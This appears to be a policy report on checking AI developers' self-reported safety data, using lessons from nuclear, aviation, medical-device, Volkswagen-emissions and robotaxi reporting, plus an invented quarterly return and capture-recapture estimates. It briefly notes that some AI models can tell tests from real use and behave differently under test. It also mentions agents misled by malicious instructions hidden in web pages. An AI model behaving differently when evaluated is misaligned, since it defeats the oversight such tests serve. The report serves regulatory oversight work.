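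It is less clear that the indicators identified the plants with problems. The NRC used data from 1995 to 1997 to set the thresholds for scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) and several safety systems, so that about 5% of plants would fall outside green, the best rating, on each indicator. But the NRC's *Performance Indicator Program Evaluation* found that only 0.34% of indicator results were outside green in 2005, and that nine of the 15 indicators it covered stayed green at every plant all year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006) that the NRC's oversight as a whole was weak at spotting the early signs of a plant in decline.

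One explanation for all the green ratings is that plants became safer. Annual scrams are now roughly half what they were in the early 2000s, and scrams are hard to conceal. Another is that operators became more reluctant to count doubtful events. Operators must report any event that could have prevented a safety system from working, and they also count these events for an indicator. Idaho National Laboratory read the same event reports for the NRC and counted more failures than the operators did. The disagreement was partly about potential failures, which operators had reported more often before the indicator scheme began. The rules were unclear, so this doesn't prove manipulation, but one would expect this pattern once a count affects a company's rating.

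Disputes of this kind continue, including one over another indicator, which counts unplanned power changes of more than 20%. Operators at the Hatch plant stabilised the reactor just short of a 20% reduction, then held it between roughly 78% and 82% of full power. Benney (2026), in *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*, records the industry's position that what happened after the initial reduction shouldn't count.

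More seriously, an indicator can miss the hazard altogether. In March 2002, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. GAO (2004) called it the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response* recounts that on a single day in April 2002, the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was among the country's top-performing plants and reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety margins. No indicator measured corrosion. The leakage indicator covered only leaks whose source the plant had identified, and a group from the NRC and the industry later agreed that it should track unidentified leaks instead.

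The NRC has ended the separate annual check of indicators. King argued that inspectors could verify the indicators during other inspections, where they could choose what to examine. He also said inspectors thought the annual check took more time than its safety value justified. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the commissioners' approval in March. The change is part of a 38% cut in inspection hours, and the NRC's staff must later assess the combined effects. Saving this time is reasonable if errors stay rare, but the low error rate comes from years when plants expected an annual check.

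An AI regulator could probably copy the NRC's sampling at modest cost. An inspector could ask for a developer's incident files and check them against the number of incidents it reported. The conditions that make the sampling work would be harder to reproduce. The NRC stations at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and the law separately requires plants to report individual events. A chatbot's harmful reply, however, may leave no record outside the developer's own logs.

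### Aviation: data pooled for learning

US airlines share much more detailed data than nuclear plants do, in exchange for agreed limits on its use. In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs it. Dozens of airlines contribute recordings from their aircraft's instruments and voluntary safety reports from pilots and other staff. MITRE removes identifying details, and the participants agree to use the results for safety and not for punishment.

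The pool can reveal hazards that no single airline would notice. Suppose pilots from six airlines occasionally get a warning that they are too close to the ground at the same point on the same approach. Each airline would see only two or three odd flights, but an analyst with all the data could see that the route is badly placed. An airline can also compare its own rate of events such as unstable landings with the pool's rate, without its competitors learning the result.

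Pooled data is much less useful for judging one company. If ten airlines fly equally often, and nine have 2 unstable approaches per 1,000 flights while the tenth has 12, the pooled rate is 3. A regulator who sees only the pooled rate can't distinguish this from ten airlines at 3 each. In 2013, the transportation department's inspector general complained that the FAA's own inspectors had only limited access to the system.

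Removing the anonymity wouldn't make the voluntary reports a reliable way to compare airlines' safety. An airline whose pilots report many mistakes may be more dangerous than its rivals, or its pilots may trust the company not to punish them. If the FAA ranked airlines by their reports, an airline could most easily improve its rank by discouraging reporting, and the pool would lose the information that makes it valuable. The instrument recordings are less affected because they don't depend on a pilot's decision to speak up, but the airlines still supply them on the understanding that nobody will use them for enforcement.

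AI developers might benefit from a similar pool. If the same web page trick worked on agents from several companies, a shared record would reveal the pattern sooner than each company's own files. But a regulator testing one developer's safety claim would need a separate set of figures that names the company and that the company is legally required to report. Using one set for both purposes would probably undermine its value for learning.

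### Medical devices: summaries the public couldn't see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) legally requires medical device makers to report safety problems, and the reports name the company, but for about two decades the agency kept many of the results out of public view. Makers normally have to file an individual report when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctions in a way that could do so. The FDA publishes these reports in a database that doctors and researchers search. From the late 1990s, it let some makers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead, an arrangement called alternative summary reporting. One spreadsheet could cover thousands of events, none of which appeared in the public database.

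In March 2019 Kaiser Health News, a non-profit news service, reported that medical device makers had filed at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 in summaries outside the FDA's public database. Its main example was the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue inside the body. For 2016 the public database listed 84 stapler injuries or malfunctions, and the summaries contained nearly 10,000 more. The public database therefore held under 1% of the stapler incidents reported to the FDA for that year.

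The FDA ended its summary reporting programme in 2019 and released the old summaries, which covered about 5.7 million incidents. Its count of reports on surgical staplers rose from about 41,000 to about 110,000 once it included the summaries, though the larger count covered a slightly longer period. In 2021 the agency moved staplers for internal use into a stricter category, so makers now have to submit them for review before sale. Disclosure may not have been the only cause of this change, because the individual reports already included hundreds of deaths and the FDA had begun to examine staplers before it released the summaries.

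No one has shown that the makers lied in these summaries. But surgeons and researchers consulted a public record without knowing that it left out most of the events, so they couldn't question the FDA's judgement or make an informed choice of their own. Even the full count didn't include the number of operations in which staplers were used, so it couldn't show how often a stapler failed per operation or whether stitches would have been safer.

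This case is closely relevant to data summaries for AI. A regulator may have good reasons to keep some figures confidential, but it could at least disclose that a confidential set exists, how many events it contains and which products it covers. A surgeon who had those three facts in 2016 would have known not to rely on the 84 public reports.

### Volkswagen: true results from an unrepresentative test

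Disclosure wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions, because the official results were accurate for the official test. Car makers largely test their own vehicles, running them on rollers in a laboratory under a standard procedure, and submit the results to regulators. Volkswagen had written software that recognised the procedure from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had run. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road.

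Researchers uncovered Volkswagen's diesel emissions fraud without looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure how cleanly diesel cars in the United States ran in ordinary use. In 2013 the university's engineers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on roads in California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers in a laboratory.

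Volkswagen first blamed technical faults for its diesel cars' high emissions and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, with regulators threatening to withhold approval for the next year's models, the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

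Tests of three cars were enough to raise concern because the discrepancy was so large, but they couldn't show that Volkswagen had cheated or how many cars were involved. Regulators got the explanation only after they had a measurement that Volkswagen couldn't account for and a sanction that it feared. The engineers didn't need access to the software, because anyone with the right equipment could measure the exhaust.

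AI systems may behave differently under test even without a dishonest programmer, since some models can tell a test from real use. The nearest equivalent to the road test is for outsiders to use the public product through ordinary accounts, without the developer knowing which accounts are theirs. Like any test, that wouldn't measure how often people come to harm, because the harm doesn't all occur in one place where someone could measure it.

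### Toxic releases: air monitors and digit tests

American factories report each year how much of certain chemicals they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each plant's figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Plants often estimate their releases instead of measuring them. The reported totals fell a great deal after the inventory began, which might mean that plants released less or that they estimated more optimistically.

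*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that companies reported with concentrations at the EPA's own pollution monitors. Companies reported large drops, but the monitors did not always record similar ones. This is reason to doubt the reported totals, but it doesn't show whether any particular company misreported, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, and their readings change with the wind.

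They also examined the numbers themselves, using a regularity called Benford's law. In many collections of figures that range from small to very large, the first digit is much more often 1 than 9. The expected share of figures that begin with the digit d is:

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

The reason is easiest to see in a quantity that grows by a steady percentage. It has to double to get from 100 to 200, and its first digit is 1 the whole way. It needs to grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends far less time beginning with 9. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly. The table compares Benford's law with the extreme case of someone who uses each first digit equally often.

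| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benford's law | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Every digit equally | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

Honestly reported numbers don't always follow Benford's law, under which first digits become steadily rarer from 1 to 9, so De Marchi and Hamilton first checked the concentrations measured by monitors. If a chemical's measured concentrations followed the law, its reported emissions should have shown a similar pattern. For lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, the reported figures didn't fit, which suggested that some plants had reported them inaccurately.

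Later work is more reassuring. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied digit tests to lead figures over time and concluded that they had become more accurate. The inventory as a whole also fits Benford's law fairly well, so large-scale fabrication is unlikely.

A good fit is weak evidence about any one company, though. If 50 figures out of 1,000 were invented, with every first digit equally likely, the expected number beginning with 1 would fall from 301 to about 292. That number typically varies by about 15 in either direction by chance, so the test would nearly always miss the fraud. If half the figures were invented, the expected number would fall to about 206, and the test would easily detect the fraud.

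The test also can't detect a consistent understatement. If a company halves every figure, the first digits still follow Benford's law, because the law holds whatever the unit of measurement. A company that leaves out a random fifth of its releases would also pass. An honest plant can fail, because the inventory lets plants report small releases as a range, such as 11 to 499 pounds. Analysts who replace that range with its approximate midpoint, 250, can end up with too many figures that begin with 2.

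Digit tests would be of little use on most AI summaries. A quarterly report might contain 20 figures, which is far too few, and many of the interesting ones stay within a narrow range. If a developer's share of flagged users moves between 0.11% and 0.19%, every figure begins with 1, which isn't evidence for or against the developer's honesty. The test might be worth running on a large table, such as daily conversation counts for every country and product, but only to choose which underlying records to inspect. A developer that produces its figures by computer could also adjust them to pass the test.

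### When self-reported summaries proved reliable

The most dependable figures in these cases counted events that leave several records and need little interpretation. A scram appears in the operating log, an event report and the plant's electricity output, so it is hard to dispute. The count of safety system failures depended on what a plant considered a reasonable expectation, and it was lower than an outside reader's count of the same reports. For AI developers, counts of requests and account suspensions resemble counts of scrams, while counts of harmful replies are closer to those of safety system failures because they require more interpretation.

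Someone outside the reporting company also had to be able to check the figures against another source. NRC inspectors could use the plant's records, and the engineers in California could measure the cars' exhaust. These checks didn't have to be large. The inspections took 30 hours a year at a nuclear site, and the engineers tested three cars. But the company couldn't control them. Volkswagen did in practice control the official test, because its cars could recognise it, so more laboratory tests would have been just as misleading.

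Consequences also affected how companies reported, for better and for worse. Nuclear plants risked a violation if they reported an inaccurate figure, and Volkswagen confessed only when it stood to lose a year's sales. But penalizing a company for an accurate figure that shows poor safety gives it a reason to argue that some events shouldn't count, as the disputes over safety system failures and the Hatch power change suggest. The airlines' pool avoids this problem by having no penalties, but this removes most of its value for enforcement. It seems best for a regulator to punish omissions and false statements severely and to treat a high incident count as a reason to investigate further.

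Inspectors, records and legal penalties do not ensure that safety figures measure the right thing. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had all three, but its figures did not cover corrosion. Regulators therefore need other sources, such as complaints, news reports or inspections without a fixed checklist, to learn about harms that their reporting forms leave out.

Five cases are also a small and biased sample. The Volkswagen and hidden device report cases are famous because somebody exposed them, and an industry whose false figures nobody has checked would look like a success. The best evidence of accurate self-reporting comes from nuclear power, where inspectors checked every year and seldom found serious errors, but working conditions in that industry are the least like an AI developer's.

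## Which data fields a summary needs

An AI regulator that asks developers only for the figures they already keep could miss a serious hazard, just as the NRC's indicators did not reveal the corrosion at Davis-Besse. It is safer to start from developers' claims and work out which figures could disprove each one.

### From claims to fields

| Claim | Minimum fields | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
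| Serious incidents are rarer than a stated rate | Number of serious incidents, the definition behind the count, exposure over the same period | More incidents than chance would explain at that rate |
| Incidents never exceed a stated severity | Severity of each incident on a fixed scale | One confirmed incident above that level |
| The system is safer than what it replaces | Incidents and exposure for both, by place and type of use | A rate as high or higher, after allowing for chance |
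| A new version is safer than the last | Incidents and exposure for each version, dates of any change in detection | The same |
| A safeguard reduces harm | Incidents and exposure with the safeguard on and off, and how the company decided who got it | The same |
| The system never does certain things without approval | Number of those actions, and how many lacked approval | One confirmed case |
| The system can't do a certain dangerous thing | A short record of each confirmed case, with version and safeguard state | One confirmed case |

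For a summary to support a claim, the regulator also needs to know how the company found its incidents and how often it later corrected its counts.

Several of these fields need careful definition. The definition has to specify, for example, whether it counts if an agent deletes the wrong files but the customer restores them from a backup within the hour. The severity scale needs a "not known" category, because a company could otherwise enter unclear cases as harmless. Of the 159 robotaxi crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their study, 14 had unknown injury severity, compared with six that had a serious injury.

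A model's name also does not reliably identify its version. A developer can change a model's standing instructions, filters or tools without changing its name, and any of these changes can affect how often the model causes harm. The version field should therefore change whenever any of them does.

A summary also needs a field for the agent's degree of autonomy. An agent that drafts a payment for someone to approve carries less risk than one that sends the money itself, even if both run on the same model. Without this field, a company could offset a poor record on unsupervised work with many safe drafts.

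### Data points that governments could request

Stein and colleagues drew up a preliminary list of nine data points, with a use and a drawback for each.

| Data point | Use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of use | Shows how common AI applications are and how fast they grow | Coarse, and a survey may be enough |
| Use by industry | Can reveal over-reliance or market concentration in critical sectors | Could show competitors gaps in the market |
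| Use by location | Lets researchers compare economic outcomes with regional AI use | The same |
| Time when the model is unavailable | Helps to limit harm from outages as reliance grows | Competition already gives hosts a reason to avoid outages |
| Intended purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening job applicants | Helps regulators to set priorities | Could show competitors gaps in the market |
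| Degree of tool use, such as web browsing | Indicates how far the AI could act on its own | The specific tools may be proprietary |
| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Supports research on flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy, and people who know they are sharing may not be typical |
| Misuse figures, such as declined requests and closed accounts | Measures the scale of misuse and how well safeguards work | May reward companies for detecting less, and may inform attackers |
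| Incident reports | Helps to prevent repeated failures and respond to crises | Cost, and the difficulty of defining an incident |

Most of these would help a government track how AI spreads through an economy, but fewer would help it test a safety claim. The list omits the system's version, how a company found an incident, and later corrections, although Stein and colleagues offer it only as a starting point. Chat logs are also closer to underlying records than to a data summary.

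Reported misuse can fall because a company detects less of it. Suppose 5,000 accounts on a service break its rules in a year, and the company finds and closes 2,000 of them. The next year, the same number of accounts break the rules, but the company cuts its monitoring budget and closes only 500. It could present the 75% fall in the reported figure as progress. A rival with the same amount of misuse that kept investing in detection and closed 2,000 accounts would appear to have four times as much.

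The number of accounts a company closes is useful evidence, and a regulator could ask for it along with two other numbers: the size of a random sample of accounts that the company had not flagged, and how many rule-breakers its reviewers found in that sample. If closures fell from one year to the next but the sample showed that far more rule-breakers remained in the second year, the fall would not suggest that misuse had declined. The sample works less well for very rare misuse.

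### Proposals for road vehicles

People who work with robotaxi data have already had to decide many of these details. Teoh and colleagues drew their recommendations from reading hundreds of crash narratives, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. They want researchers to be able to download the latest file and get results immediately, as they already can with other national crash databases.

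To get there, they would have NHTSA keep one record per crash, or at least mark which of several records is the most complete. The crash needs its own identifier, separate from the company's, because two automated cars can hit each other, as two pairs of Cruise cars did in 2023. They also recommend:

- Injury codes on the KABCO scale, which US police use and which runs from K for killed to O for no injury. The existing categories look similar but don't match it exactly.
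- Standard codes for the type of crash and for damage such as a dented panel or broken glass, since "minor damage" can mean many things.
- The mode of operation immediately before impact, with separate codes for a remote person who drives the car and one who only advises it.
- A ban on blacking out a whole narrative.
- Mileage by month and location, split between driverless and supervised operation.

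Nothing on this list would reveal how the driving software works. The mode field is particularly relevant to AI agents because a person may take over partway through a task. A record showing only that the agent was active at some point isn't enough to determine whether the agent or the person made the harmful decision.

The *AV Safety Data Act*, a bill from US Senator Edward Markey, would require monthly reports of miles travelled, of crashes, injuries and deaths, and of sudden, unexpected braking, according to his office's summary. The bill is also meant to write the existing crash-reporting duty into statute, so that no administration can weaken or repeal it.

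The braking field is meant to reveal danger before anyone gets hurt. Markey's office argues that hard stops suggest a car couldn't handle the situation. Sometimes they do, but a car that brakes hard for a child running into the road has done the right thing. A company could also reduce its count of hard stops by making its cars slower to brake, which might cause more crashes.

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2022), a report by the British research company TRL for the UK transport department, specifies a minimum dataset for low-speed automated vehicles on urban roads. It separates lagging measures, which record harm that has happened, from leading measures, which record signs of risk. Lagging measures are accurate but record rare events, while leading measures record more frequent events, many of which turn out to be harmless.

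If 10% of the events that trigger a leading measure are collisions, 60% are clear near misses and 30% are false alarms, the measure gives analysts seven times as many useful events as collisions alone would. If 10% are collisions and the rest are false alarms, it adds no useful events beyond the collisions. Chapman's seven tests for a leading measure include how closely it tracks safety, how easily someone could manipulate the results, and how comparable the results are between vehicles. Sudden braking, for example, might track safety closely but be easy to manipulate.

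The threshold that triggers recording also matters. An existing standard for automated vehicles' data recorders starts recording at a change in speed equivalent to about 1.13 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. Chapman recommends 0.5 g for slow urban vehicles and suggests 0.3 g for near misses. Even these lower thresholds could miss a collision with a pedestrian, because a person is too light to slow a vehicle much, so Chapman adds a separate sensor trigger for such collisions.

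Much of TRL's dataset describes underlying records, such as the positions of nearby objects for ten seconds before and after an event. A regulator could receive counts compiled from these records and ask for the records only when a count looked wrong. Chapman presents the specification as a starting point for discussion and acknowledges that the link between leading measures and actual harm is hard to establish with current data.

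The most detailed of these proposals came from the US road-safety agency. NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024) described a voluntary scheme, AV STEP, for companies that operate automated vehicles. Participants would have reported every quarter, separately for each area of operation. Besides mileage and crashes, the reports would have covered:

- Each time staff had to go out and recover a vehicle, with the place, duration and reason.
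- Physical contacts too slight to count as reportable crashes.
- Counts of abrupt acceleration, braking and jerk (a sudden change in acceleration).
- Six kinds of unplanned interruption to the automated driving.

One of those six kinds was remote assistance that changed the car's plan. The company wouldn't have counted a case where the remote worker only confirmed the car's plan to pass an obstacle. The same distinction would work for AI agents, since a user correcting the agent's plan is stronger evidence of a problem than a user approving it.

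NHTSA acknowledged the usual objections to counting disengagements but kept the field because the counts can show how one system performs on the same route over time, for example by identifying a difficult junction. This use is narrower than ranking companies and much easier to defend.

The agency was less sure who should set the thresholds for abrupt movements. Companies could propose the ones they already used, which would cost less and might be stricter than any NHTSA would impose. Default thresholds would make reports more consistent but could discourage companies from offering stricter ones. An AI regulator would face the same choice about the score at which a developer's classifier flags a conversation. It could ask for two counts of flagged conversations, one at the developer's threshold and one at a common threshold.

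The proposal also includes a useful test of whether data is non-proprietary. It would have required companies running vehicles without a backup driver to propose safe-driving metrics that somebody could, in principle, measure without proprietary access to the driving system, such as with a separately installed device. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a record that the customer or a third party already keeps. A bank, for instance, has a record of the payments an agent made, even if it knows nothing about the model.

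NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's law firm note *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so none of this came into force. NHTSA's official notice attributes the withdrawal to the agency's own re-evaluation, the public comments and progress on other automated-driving work. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, still called for "national data-sharing initiatives" in a July letter quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), but the quoted passage doesn't specify which data.

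### Registries and adverse event reports

A robotaxi usually has one operator, whereas an AI product may involve a developer, a host and an application provider. If all three report the same incident using different names for the model, a regulator may count it three times. The incident may also go unreported if each assumes that another will report it.

Under some proposals, governments would keep a registry of AI models. For data summaries, the main benefit would be a common identifier. A host could file its usage figures under the identifier, an application provider could file complaints under it, and the regulator could link the two. A registry that listed only a model's name and maker would be less useful, because it wouldn't distinguish between versions. Registration alone also wouldn't provide any data on incidents or exposure.

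Adverse event reporting would supply the summary's incident data. Lindsey Gailmard and others have proposed such a system for AI, and the California report on frontier AI policy recommended one too. Stein and colleagues describe several possible forms, including compulsory reports of major incidents, an ombudsman to whom citizens could report harm, and a system for collecting data on AI incidents from the regulators of individual industries. As a cheap first step, they suggest that governments monitor public sources for evidence of harm.

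Reports from outside the company are especially valuable for harms that the developer's own systems can't detect, such as a job applicant's unfair rejection. But the number of reports also depends on how many people know they can complain, so news coverage of an ombudsman could double complaints even if the AI has become no more harmful. A system that collects outside reports therefore needs exposure figures from companies and a field for who reported each event.

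*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) also proposes including near misses and a detailed account of why each incident happened. Knowing the causes matters for prevention, but free-text explanations are hard to count and more likely to contain trade secrets. The summary should probably include only a short code for the cause, with the detailed account left to a follow-up inquiry in serious cases.

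### What stands in for a mile

Miles driven are an imperfect measure of exposure because some streets are more dangerous than others. The number of tasks an AI performs is a less consistent measure because tasks also vary in size, from renaming a file to spending a day rebuilding a company's accounts.

Suppose two agents each have a one in 10 million chance of causing serious harm with any single action. The first agent's tasks take five actions on average, so a million tasks involve 5 million actions and produce about 0.5 serious incidents. The second agent's tasks take 200 actions on average, so a million tasks produce about 20. The second agent would cause about 40 times as many serious incidents per task, although each of its actions is no more likely to cause harm.

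Counting incidents per action would give these two agents the same rate. But if a developer changed an agent so that it took twice as many steps to do the same work, and the extra steps were harmless, the rate would halve while just as many people came to harm. Counting per token has the same weakness, because a model that writes longer notes to itself uses more tokens. Counting per hour of operation would favour slow agents, because they take more hours to do the same work.

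The best substitute for the mile used in vehicle crash rates is probably a consequential action, which changes something outside the agent's own workspace, such as sending a message, making a payment, deleting a file or running code on someone else's computer. Most direct harm can occur through these actions, and adding reasoning to a task doesn't increase their number. They differ in risk, so the summary should count each type separately. For a service that makes 3 million payments, it should give the share of payments that were wrong, which anyone can compare with another service's share.

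Counting only consequential actions leaves out agents that just give advice, even though somebody may follow bad advice. Tasks are also easier for customers to understand, and a promise about tasks has to be tested with data on tasks. A summary should therefore report both tasks and consequential actions, and the developer should state in advance which one its claim refers to.

### A specimen return

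The figures below are invented. They describe one quarter of an AI agent service that does office work for businesses. The developer has made three claims:

- The agent causes fewer than one serious incident per million tasks, whether or not a person is watching.
- A new filter, which blocks malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails, reduces serious incidents.
- The agent can't help anyone break into a company's network.

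| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period | April to June, filed on 31 July |
| Version | 4.2 throughout, with no other changes |
| Setting | Business customers: 28 million tasks in the US, 12 million elsewhere |
| Tools | Web browsing in all tasks, 3 million payments, 9 million messages sent |
| Serious incident | An action the user didn't ask for that costs over $10,000 or exposes personal data |
| Severity | 22 incidents at level 3 and 2 at level 4, the highest; 5 others not yet graded |
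| Safeguard | Filter on for a random half of customers during its introduction |
| Detection | Customers reported 16 serious incidents and the automatic monitor found 12, including 4 that customers also reported |
| Corrections | Previous quarter's count raised from 17 to 21 |

| Person watching? | Filter | Tasks | Serious incidents | Per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 18 million | 2 | 0.11 |
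| Yes | Off | 18 million | 6 | 0.33 |
| No | On | 2 million | 3 | 1.5 |
| No | Off | 2 million | 13 | 6.5 |
| All tasks | | 40 million | 24 | 0.6 |

The return refutes the claim about frequency, even though the overall rate of 0.6 per million appears to confirm it. When nobody was watching, the agent caused 16 serious incidents in 4 million tasks, or four per million. If the true rate were one per million, the chance of 16 or more incidents in a quarter would be about five in a million. A form without the first column would have hidden this higher rate.

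The detection and correction fields make the result worse for the developer. The monitor caught only four of the 16 incidents that customers reported, so the monitor and customers probably both missed some others. If corrections raise this quarter's count by the same proportion as last quarter's, it will reach about 30.

The data better support the claim about the filter. Customers with the filter had five serious incidents in 20 million tasks, and those without it had 19 in the same number of tasks. The rate ratio is 5/19, or 0.26. Dividing and multiplying it by e^(1.96 × √(1/5 + 1/19)), or 2.68, gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.70. The filter therefore seems to prevent between 30% and 90% of serious incidents. If the developer had claimed that it prevents at least half, these data could not have confirmed or refuted the claim.

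This assumes that the company looked equally hard for incidents in both groups and that the incidents were independent. If one malicious web page caused eight of the 19, the evidence would be weaker than it looks, so the return could include a code for incidents with a common cause.

The return provides no evidence about the claim that the agent can't help anyone break into a network. Its definition covers only actions that the user didn't ask for, so it excludes attacks that a criminal asks the agent to help with. With an added field for confirmed misuse, a single case could refute the claim.

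### How much detail is worth its cost

If a regulator asked for every possible breakdown, many cells would cover too few tasks to test a claim about rare incidents. Dividing the specimen return by supervision, filter, two versions, five regions and ten industries would produce 400 cells, averaging 100,000 tasks each. With only 24 serious incidents, at least 376 of those cells would have no incidents. By the rule of three, a cell of average size with no incidents shows only that the rate is below about 30 per million, which is too loose a bound to test a claim of one per million.

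The regulator would do better to collect exposure in a moderately detailed table and a short coded record for each serious incident, much as Teoh and colleagues recommend for crashes. With 24 records, it could group the incidents in whatever way a claim required. The company would produce the exposure table only once per quarter and wouldn't have to guess which breakdowns anyone might want.

Some fields also take much more work to collect than others. Software can record the version, the tools, the filter's state and the number of tasks automatically, as long as the company sets this up before launch, but staff have to grade severity and review unflagged cases. If a regulator has to reduce that work, it should let companies grade minor incidents less thoroughly rather than drop the review of unflagged cases, because without that review a low count is weak evidence that incidents are rare.

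Some developers could reasonably report less than others. Stein and Dunlop mention arguments for limiting usage monitoring to businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries, partly because monitoring ordinary people's chats threatens privacy and political freedom. Small companies could also be exempted from quarterly tables, but they should still report serious incidents, because a small company can run a dangerous service.

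Nobody yet knows which fields will be most useful for AI. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments request a data point, analyse it, judge its usefulness and then decide what to ask next. Chapman also wants thresholds to change as evidence accumulates, but warns against constantly changing the target for manufacturers. One compromise would be to fix the form for a year at a time and, whenever it changes, use the old and new definitions side by side for a period.

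## Methods for checking that reported figures are true

A developer can fill in every field of a well-designed form and still report false figures. It might grade a serious incident as minor, overstate how much people use its system, or leave incidents out. Omissions are the hardest to detect because they leave nothing on the form to question. A regulator can check for all three by investigating without the developer's help, asking for its files, sending in auditors, or requiring it to change its systems so that it can prove its figures. Each method requires more of the developer than the one before, but the more demanding methods aren't always better at finding omissions.

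### Comparing reports with outside sources

The least demanding check is to look for the same events in someone else's records. For a robotaxi, these include police reports, insurance claims and hospital admissions. For an AI agent, they include customers' complaints and a bank or mail provider's records of what the agent did. Cloud hosts can help check usage figures, which a developer has a reason to overstate if it wants a low incident rate. A host that billed for 30 million requests can contradict a developer that claims 50 million, as long as the two aren't the same company.

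Unlike a digit test, this kind of comparison can reveal a missing event. One confirmed incident that should be in the report but isn't is enough to show an omission. But each outside source also has gaps. Drivers don't report many minor crashes to the police, and insurers see only the crashes that lead to a claim. A hospital that treats someone who followed a chatbot's advice may never learn about the chatbot.

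A regulator has to match reported events one by one, because errors can cancel out in the totals. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, describe an earlier study of tuberculosis deaths in Norway, where two registers had similar totals. When researchers compared the individual deaths, they found that the mortality register had missed about a third and wrongly included about a third. Matching requires at least a date, a place and a system version for each event.

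Reports of the same incident can be hard to match. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that reporting forms ask for an incident's end date without defining it, so one organisation may enter the day the harm stopped and another the day the company fixed the system. Two honest reports of one incident could then look like reports of two. A loose matching rule has the opposite effect and can link records that don't describe the same incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' securities filings and counted an incident as covered if the filing disclosed that type of risk. It acknowledges that a stricter text match would have found fewer incidents covered. That rule suits a study of risk disclosure, but a regulator couldn't accept a general mention of data loss as a report of a particular data loss.

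Public databases of AI incidents are an outside source, but most of their entries come from the press. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six hurdles that an incident must clear to be included. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. If half of the incidents reaching each hurdle cleared it, fewer than 2% would clear all six (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016). The actual share is unknown and surely varies between kinds of incident, since a shocking reply that goes viral is much more likely to be included than slow harm to people journalists seldom write about.

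The documentation for *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of publicly reported failures of AI agents, warns against using it to estimate how common failures are or to rank companies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that governments support such databases partly to cross-check what industry reports. That seems a good use for them if the regulator looks for specific incidents missing from a company's reports and doesn't treat a long list as evidence that the company is dangerous.

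### Estimating what both sources missed

Two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of how many events are on neither. Suppose a developer reports 80 incidents, an outside source finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. If the outside source finds incidents without regard to whether the developer knows about them, its 50 are like a random sample of all incidents. The developer had 40 of those 50, so its capture rate is about 80%. If 80 incidents are 80% of the total, the total is 100:

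estimated total = (80 × 50) / 40 = 100

The two lists together contain 90 different incidents, so about ten are on neither. This method is called capture–recapture, a name that comes from wildlife research. A Danish biologist used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord.

Chance also makes these estimates uncertain. Finding 40 of 50 incidents is compatible with a true capture rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%, and the uncertainty is much larger when the lists are short. In the invented quarterly return for an office agent, customers reported 16 serious incidents and the automatic monitor found 12, with four on both lists. The formula gives a total of 48 incidents, twice the 24 that the developer reported, but with so small an overlap the true total could be anything from 24 to more than 100.

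Gjertsen and colleagues had an unusual opportunity to test the method in Norway, where employers must by law report fatal work accidents to the labour inspectorate. For 2000 to 2003, the inspectorate had 171 deaths from such accidents in land-based industries, the national mortality register had 141, and 98 were in both. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 246 deaths, 32 more than the 214 in the two registers combined. Two registers of compensation claims contained exactly 32 deaths that were in neither of the first two.

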